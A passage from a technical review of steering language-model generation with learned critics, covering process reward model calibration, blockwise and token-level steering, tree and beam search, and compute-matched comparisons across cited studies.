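The running total was more accurate in both columns, and its 95% confidence intervals exclude 50%, while those of the ordinary critics include it. But the advantage is small, and even the best critic was right only slightly more than half the time. The language model was fixed in this comparison, so a changing target can't be the only reason PPO critics do badly. The filter in the last column removes only part of the noise, because about a third of pure-noise changes exceed one standard error.

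Another, seemingly much stronger result for TPPO mostly shows the benefit of keeping the critic's scores in the valid range, and is little evidence about how well the critic ranks siblings. PPO uses the difference between the final score and the critic's score. In the last four training checkpoints, TPPO gave this difference the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO did. The final score is always 0 or 1 and the TPPO critic's scores always lie between them, so the sign depends only on whether the answer passed. An ordinary critic can get the sign wrong by giving a score above 1 or below 0.

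Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their widely spaced positions can miss changes between them. None of these tests measures the differences between single-token siblings, which token-by-token steering relies on. The five-way test in *VinePPO* comes closest, but its candidates were whole reasoning steps.

### Process reward models are usually too optimistic

A process reward model is a network trained to score the steps of a worked solution. Developers often use one as a ready-made critic and read its score as the probability of a correct final answer. Park and colleagues tested this reading by comparing the scores with rollout success rates for six language models. Their main test used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH500 and on problems from AIME, a harder American school competition.

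The scores were mostly too high. Overestimates accounted for at least 70% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. On MATH500, the calibration error was largest for the weakest language model. On AIME, it was largest for two models trained for long reasoning, perhaps because their wrong solutions look more convincing.

Some of this optimism comes from treating the score as the chance of success, which depends on which language model finishes the answer. The process reward model doesn't receive that information, so it can give the same prefix the same score for a strong model and a weak one, and the score can't be right for both. A step can also be correct and still leave a weak model with a problem it can't finish.

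The training labels can add to the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to label a step from rollouts. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.1 and there are eight rollouts, the hard label is 1 with probability

1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

A network that predicted hard labels perfectly would score this prefix at 0.57 and look badly overconfident against the true success rate of 0.1. It would still rank prefixes correctly, because the probability of at least one success rises with the success rate. But when success is rare, tilted sampling would favor better prefixes too weakly. With true rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the better prefix should get twice the weight, but these scores would give it only 1.46 times as much.

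Recalibration adjusts the scores to match measured success rates. Park and colleagues ran rollouts on 500 training problems and replaced the last layer of the process reward model with one that predicts a low, a middle and a high estimate of the success rate, a technique called quantile regression. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, instead learned the whole range of plausible success rates, using a method that guarantees that higher quantiles never get lower values. The table gives the range of expected calibration errors across the six language models, all for the same process reward model:

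| Study | Problems | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | MATH500 | 0.10–0.28 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Park and colleagues | AIME | 0.24–0.51 | 0.004–0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | MATH500 | 0.17–0.44 | 0.03–0.24 |
| Ma and colleagues | AIME | 0.56–0.77 | 0.09–0.42 |

Both methods reduced the error, but the two studies' estimates of its size differed before recalibration and differed more afterwards. When Ma and colleagues used their own version of quantile regression, the error on AIME was still 0.42 to 0.55, several times what Park and colleagues reported. Their MATH500 figures include problems used to fit the correction, so the AIME figures better indicate performance on new problems.

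The lowest error in the table, 0.004, belongs to a 1-billion-parameter model that solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a critic that scored every prefix at zero would do about as well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) used only 100 labelled examples to cut calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011 in a model that judges reasoning steps. A correction fitted only on maths also worked in other subjects, except code.

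Simpler corrections apply one fixed function to every score. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses the scores, isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, and histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin. Park and colleagues found that these methods could help when a critic overrated nearly everything but often failed on AIME. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found that the same three methods had limited effect on process reward models for problems with images and did worse than quantile regression on most measures.

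No function of the score alone can separate two siblings that the critic scored equally, and a function that always rises with the score can't correct the order of two siblings that the critic misranked. Quantile regression and the method of Ma and colleagues also use the critic's internal representation of the prefix, so they could improve the ranking, but neither study measured whether they did. Both studies used the recalibrated scores to decide how many answers to draw and the original scores to choose among them. Ma and colleagues also warn that the recalibrated scores are only as good as the original process reward model's ranking allows, and that their method can't recover useful estimates when that model's signals are unreliable.

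## What steering by a critic does to output quality

A critic that ranks next steps only slightly better than chance may still be useful for steering, because small improvements add up over many choices. Small errors add up too, and the way to find out which effect is larger is to steer a model and judge its finished answers. This test needs a fair baseline. A system that draws 16 candidates at every step should at least beat the simpler method of writing 16 complete answers and picking the best, which generates about as much text.

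### Tokens, blocks and tree search

Mudgal and colleagues used their critics both for sampling every token and for choosing the best of K blocks. The base model and the critics came from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They compared methods by how much each improved the output for a given KL divergence from the base model.

The first task was to write longer replies, and length can be measured without error. Token-level steering gave a better trade-off between length and KL than retraining the model with PPO or DPO, and blockwise steering with CD-Q did better still. With 6 candidates for each block, it matched the length and KL of best-of-50. This is plausible because it makes a new choice at every block. One choice among 6 candidates adds at most 0.96 to the KL and one among 50 adds at most 2.93, so three blocks apply about as much selection as best-of-50, with about an eighth as much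 generated text.

The second task was to make replies more helpful and harmless, with a larger model as the judge. Token-level steering improved little on the retrained models. Blockwise steering improved on them substantially but did not match best-of-K. However, best-of-K used a better scorer, a reward model that picked the reply people preferred in 71% of test pairs, compared with 63% for the critics. This difference could explain the gap even if no errors built up during steering.

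Liu, Cohen and colleagues reported larger gains from tree search. When their PPO-trained model had to continue negative text in a positive tone, it succeeded 52% of the time by itself, 51% with best-of-50, and 87% with tree search (PPO-MCTS) at 50 simulations per token. On a toxicity test, PPO-MCTS lowered the average worst score among 25 samples from 0.19 to 0.12, while best-of-20 lowered it only to 0.18. The gain was much smaller for a general chatbot, whose average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75.

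The comparison gives PPO-MCTS an advantage over best-of-50, because PPO-MCTS used the true final score whenever a simulation reached the end of the text, while best-of-50 relied on the critic to pick the winner. Liu, Cohen and colleagues also roughly estimate that 50 simulations per token make generation about 100 times slower, which is about twice the compute of best-of-50, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

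Another experiment used the critic without any search, sampling among the most likely tokens according to the critic's scores alone. The chatbot's average reward fell to 0.89, about half its reward without steering. This rule is cruder than tilted sampling because it does not use the base model's relative probabilities for those tokens.

### Steering long chains of reasoning

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) steered models whose answers run to more than 10,000 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on 2.5 million completions, each labelled as correct, incorrect or unfinished. To produce these, they took existing solutions to about 45,000 maths problems, cut them off at random positions and had a small reasoning model continue from there.

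The search keeps several drafts at once. For each draft, it samples two blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps the one with the higher critic score. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished drafts, weighted by critic score. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on 120 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. All methods except the first had a budget of 256 answers.

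| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One answer | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
| Majority vote weighted by the critic | 43.2% |
| Blockwise steering, then the weighted vote | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from voting, which needs no critic. The critic adds 3.5 points by weighting finished answers and another 2.5 points by steering. The gain from steering isn't much larger than the reported uncertainty of 1.0 to 1.4 points, but another test supports it. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and kept the weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget.

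The gain also depended on the critic. With either of two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, steering added only 0.4 points to the weighted vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that such long reasoning was too unlike those models' training data. With their own critic, steering beat a plain majority vote by 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter base model but by only 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. On the 2025 AIME problems, the larger model scored 59.6% with steering and 67.0% with the majority vote.

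Steered answers averaged 11,219 tokens, so each one involved only about three choices, and errors had few chances to compound. Some of the benefit may also come from avoiding unfinished answers, since up to half of the unsteered ones hit the length limit. *KARL* (2026) applies the same method to agents for knowledge tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter critic. It also uses just two candidates per step, and puts extra computation into running more searches in parallel.

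Steering at every token can work too. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* steered Qwen3-1.7B and scored the results with a reward model not used to train the critic. The average score rose from −6.5 to 16.3 on harmful requests and from 1.8 to 5.5 on general instructions. With an ordinary Monte Carlo critic, the scores were 13.0 and 3.1, respectively. ARGS, which applies a full-answer reward model to partial text, lowered the score on general instructions to −9.6.

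When the critic steered every token, giving its scores more weight sometimes made the replies much worse. Steering only the uncertain tokens allowed a higher weight. Steering about 20% of tokens matched the quality of best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation.

### When more search stops helping

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (February 2025) reports the sharpest reversal. It compared answers from beam search with the same number generated without steering, and counted a problem as solved if at least one finished answer was correct. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark, where level 5 is the hardest.

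| Difficulty | Monte Carlo critic, 1 answer | Monte Carlo critic, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The search generated eight candidates at each step for every draft it kept, so it produced roughly eight times as much text and still fell behind. The extra text also makes its advantage with one answer less impressive.

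The measure rewards variety, which beam search reduces by copying successful drafts, but the critic's errors clearly contributed too. *Scaling Flaws* found that between 77% and 89% of failed searches with the Monte Carlo critic included a step where the search dropped every remaining draft that could still succeed. An exact critic for V_mean would not make this mistake, because it scores any draft that can succeed above one that can't.

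These percentages probably overstate how many answers a better critic would save, because many of the dropped drafts would have failed anyway. On MATH, a draft counted as able to succeed if just one of 16 rollouts reached the right answer.

A further test replaced the critic's top 8 of 64 drafts with a random draw that only slightly favoured high scores. At the weakest setting, raising a draft's score from 0 to 1 increased its odds of being picked by about 11%. At that setting, the draw kept at least one usable draft more often than the critic did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 when the test problems were harder than those in training. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring drafts resemble each other and contain the same mistake. The test measured only which drafts survived, so it doesn't show whether more final answers would be correct.

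Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, counted the tokens that each method generated. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model with its matching process reward model on 23 benchmarks:

| Method | Tokens generated | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 8 complete answers | 82 million | 72.7% |
| Best of 6 candidates for each step | 56 million | 71.6% |
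| Best of 20 candidates for each step | 187 million | 71.2% |
| Greedy steering with an adaptive number of candidates | 90 million | 70.5% |
| Beam search with four drafts | 210 million | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 894 million | 71.2% |

Taking the best of 20 candidates instead of 6 used more than three times as many tokens without improving accuracy. Greedy steering did significantly worse than choosing among complete answers, while beam search and tree search did not differ significantly from choosing among complete answers. Tree search's average is low because of one benchmark. Without that benchmark, tree search would score 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for the best of 8 answers, but would still need about ten times as much text.

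At least one of the 8 complete answers was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the process reward model missed many correct answers even when they were finished. Cinquin and colleagues argue that its scores are even less reliable earlier in an answer. The correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and 0.37 ten steps earlier. But an exact critic would probably show a similar decline, because the outcome of an unfinished answer is still uncertain.

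### What changes when only the critic changes

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two scorers in the same beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was a process reward model, and the other was the base model's own perplexity, which favours text to which the model assigns high probability. At width k, the search kept k drafts and generated k continuations of each, so a width of four meant 16 candidates per step.

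| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

This is good evidence that the scorer determines whether wider search helps. It doesn't show that search was the best use of the computation, because there was no comparison with 16 complete answers. The standard errors at width four were also large, at 1.3 to 3.7 points.

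Dalal and colleagues explain the falling scores by the upward bias in the maximum of several noisy scores. They assume one correct candidate among n, a quality gap Δ between it and the others, and independent errors with standard deviation σ. From this they derive a largest useful number of candidates,

n = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) ),

beyond which they expect search to do harm.

That harm doesn't follow from the formula. If Δ equals σ, its limit is about 2.6 candidates, but even with 16 candidates, the correct one has the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. If each candidate has the same independent chance of being correct, drawing more of them makes the top-scoring one more likely to be correct, however large σ is. Independent errors of equal size can make search wasteful, but they can't make a single choice of the top-scoring candidate worse than a random pick.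 If the losses for Llama and Mistral aren't due to chance, they suggest that perplexity systematically favoured some kinds of wrong text.

### A task where the target is known

In these studies, nobody could directly measure how far the steered text was from the target distribution. Golowich and colleagues built a "prompt-switching" task that makes this possible. The base distribution is a language model's output distribution for one prompt, and the target is the same model's output distribution for another. An answer's final score is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt. The exact value of a prefix is the same ratio for that prefix, so anyone can compute it.

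To isolate the effect of critic error, Golowich and colleagues used the same story prompt for both. The exact critic then gives every prefix a score of 1, and correct steering leaves the text unchanged. They compared this with 50 flawed critics, each of which favoured a different style, such as a news article:

V̂(s_h) = ( p_style(s_h) / p(s_h) )^(α(1 − h/H)).

Here p is the probability under the story prompt, p_style is the probability when that prompt also includes a request for the style, and α sets the strength of the error. The exponent shrinks to zero by the last token, so the critic's scores are misleading at first but correct for finished answers.

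They ran sequential Monte Carlo 200 times for each critic, with 32 drafts per run, on 64-token texts from Qwen3-0.6B. They measured critic error as the KL divergence between the target's distribution over prefixes, π*_h, and the one implied by the critic's scores, π̂_h, because the chi-squared divergence in their theorem was too noisy to estimate. They measured output error by comparing the average log-probability that the language model assigned to steered text and to target text. Critics with larger errors produced text further from the target, and this result held with other prompts and error strengths.

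Another experiment used exact critics and varied how much the target differed from the base model. Output error rose with that difference too, which fits the role of coverage in the theory. A third experiment varied the number of drafts from 2 to 128. More drafts reduced the error, and sequential Monte Carlo consistently did better than best-of-N.

The results support the theory when the aim is to reproduce a distribution. But Golowich and colleagues designed these errors to fade smoothly, and a trained critic's errors may not.

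### Why a less faithful critic can give more correct answers

Golowich and colleagues then tested steering on maths problems, where the target is the base model restricted to correct answers. They steered a small Qwen2.5 model with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 32 drafts, and returned the highest-scoring finished draft. Over 100 runs per problem, this was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, and the results on AIME were similar.

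The earlier finding that sharper, less faithful scores often gave higher accuracy comes from ten MATH500 problems and contradicts the theory's prediction. Golowich and colleagues varied the sharpness by changing a parameter λ that multiplies the log-odds behind each score. A larger λ pushes scores above 0.5 towards 1 and scores below 0.5 towards 0. They measured the accuracy of a finished draft chosen at random, so that a final selection step would not hide the effect of steering.

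Their explanation is that sharper scores remove some valid approaches along with wrong drafts. For example, suppose two methods always lead to the correct answer and everything else fails.

| Type of draft | Share under the base model | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, method A | 10% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correct, method B | 10% | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 80% | 0.30 | 0.001 |

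When the drafts are weighted by these scores, 33% are correct at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 8. But the share that use method B falls from 11% to 4%, further from the target of 50%, so the chi-squared divergence rises from 2.4 to 6.2.

The total variation distance in this example falls from 0.67 to 0.46. The chi-squared divergence gives a different result because it gives much more weight to target text that has become rare. Some of the conflict between theory and accuracy may therefore come from the choice of measure. The sample is also small, at ten problems, and the results rely on estimates of the chi-squared divergence, which were too noisy to use in the prompt-switching task.

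Guarantees about distributions remain useful for maths because every answer in the target distribution is correct, so a sampler within a total variation distance of 0.1 must be right at least 90% of the time. But a sampler that is always right can still be far from the target, because it may lack the target's variety of answers. Golowich and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a weaker goal for such tasks, that of covering some of the target's probability instead of reproducing all of it.

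### Comparisons with equal budgets

Only a few of these experiments compare methods with roughly the same amount of generated text:

| Steering method | Alternative | Budget for each | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockwise steering of a DPO-trained model (Mudgal and colleagues) | Best-of-4 from the same model | 4 drafts | About equally helpful and harmless |
| Greedy steering with adaptive candidates (Cinquin and colleagues) | Best of 8 complete answers | 90 and 82 million tokens | 70.5% and 72.7% correct |
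| Many drafts, two blocks for each (Wang and colleagues) | One draft, with all blocks as candidates | Same number of blocks | Many drafts did better |
| Many drafts, two blocks for each (Wang and colleagues) | Weighted vote without steering | 256 answers | 45.7% and 43.2% correct |
| Sequential Monte Carlo (Golowich and colleagues) | Best-of-32 | 32 drafts | At least as accurate on most problems |

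Keeping several drafts has worked best in these studies, perhaps because a single wrong choice can't ruin every draft. The evidence is mixed on whether to steer by token or by block. Mudgal and colleagues found blocks better for helpfulness, whereas *Sparse Junction Steering* matched a blockwise search with a half to a quarter of the computation by steering 20% to 40% of tokens. None of these studies compares greedy steering with tilted sampling using the same amount of computation.

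### The missing test of answer length

A direct test of whether errors compound would make the answers longer while keeping the critic and its typical error fixed. None of the language-model studies here does this. Rohatgi and colleagues varied answer length in their three-letter task, but a critic for ten-letter answers must learn a different value function than one for five-letter answers, so critic error could have changed along with length.

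Three studies come close to a direct test by varying the number of choices within an answer while keeping the critic fixed. Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems. Accuracy was highest with 4,096-token blocks and fell as blocks got shorter. An 11,000-token answer involves about 700 choices with 16-token blocks and three with 4,096-token blocks. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens and also found that shorter blocks usually gave worse results at the same KL divergence. In *Sparse Junction Steering*, steering every token was rarely best.

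Compounding errors would produce all three patterns, but each has another possible explanation. Two short blocks often differ very little, so the critic has a harder time telling them apart. Mudgal and colleagues used an upper bound on the KL, which overstates the drift more for short blocks because many candidates are identical. Steering more tokens also moves the text further from the base model, which can itself lower quality.

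The prompt-switching task could separate these effects, because researchers can sample its target directly at any length. They could keep the critic's error per token constant and extend the story from 64 tokens to several thousand.
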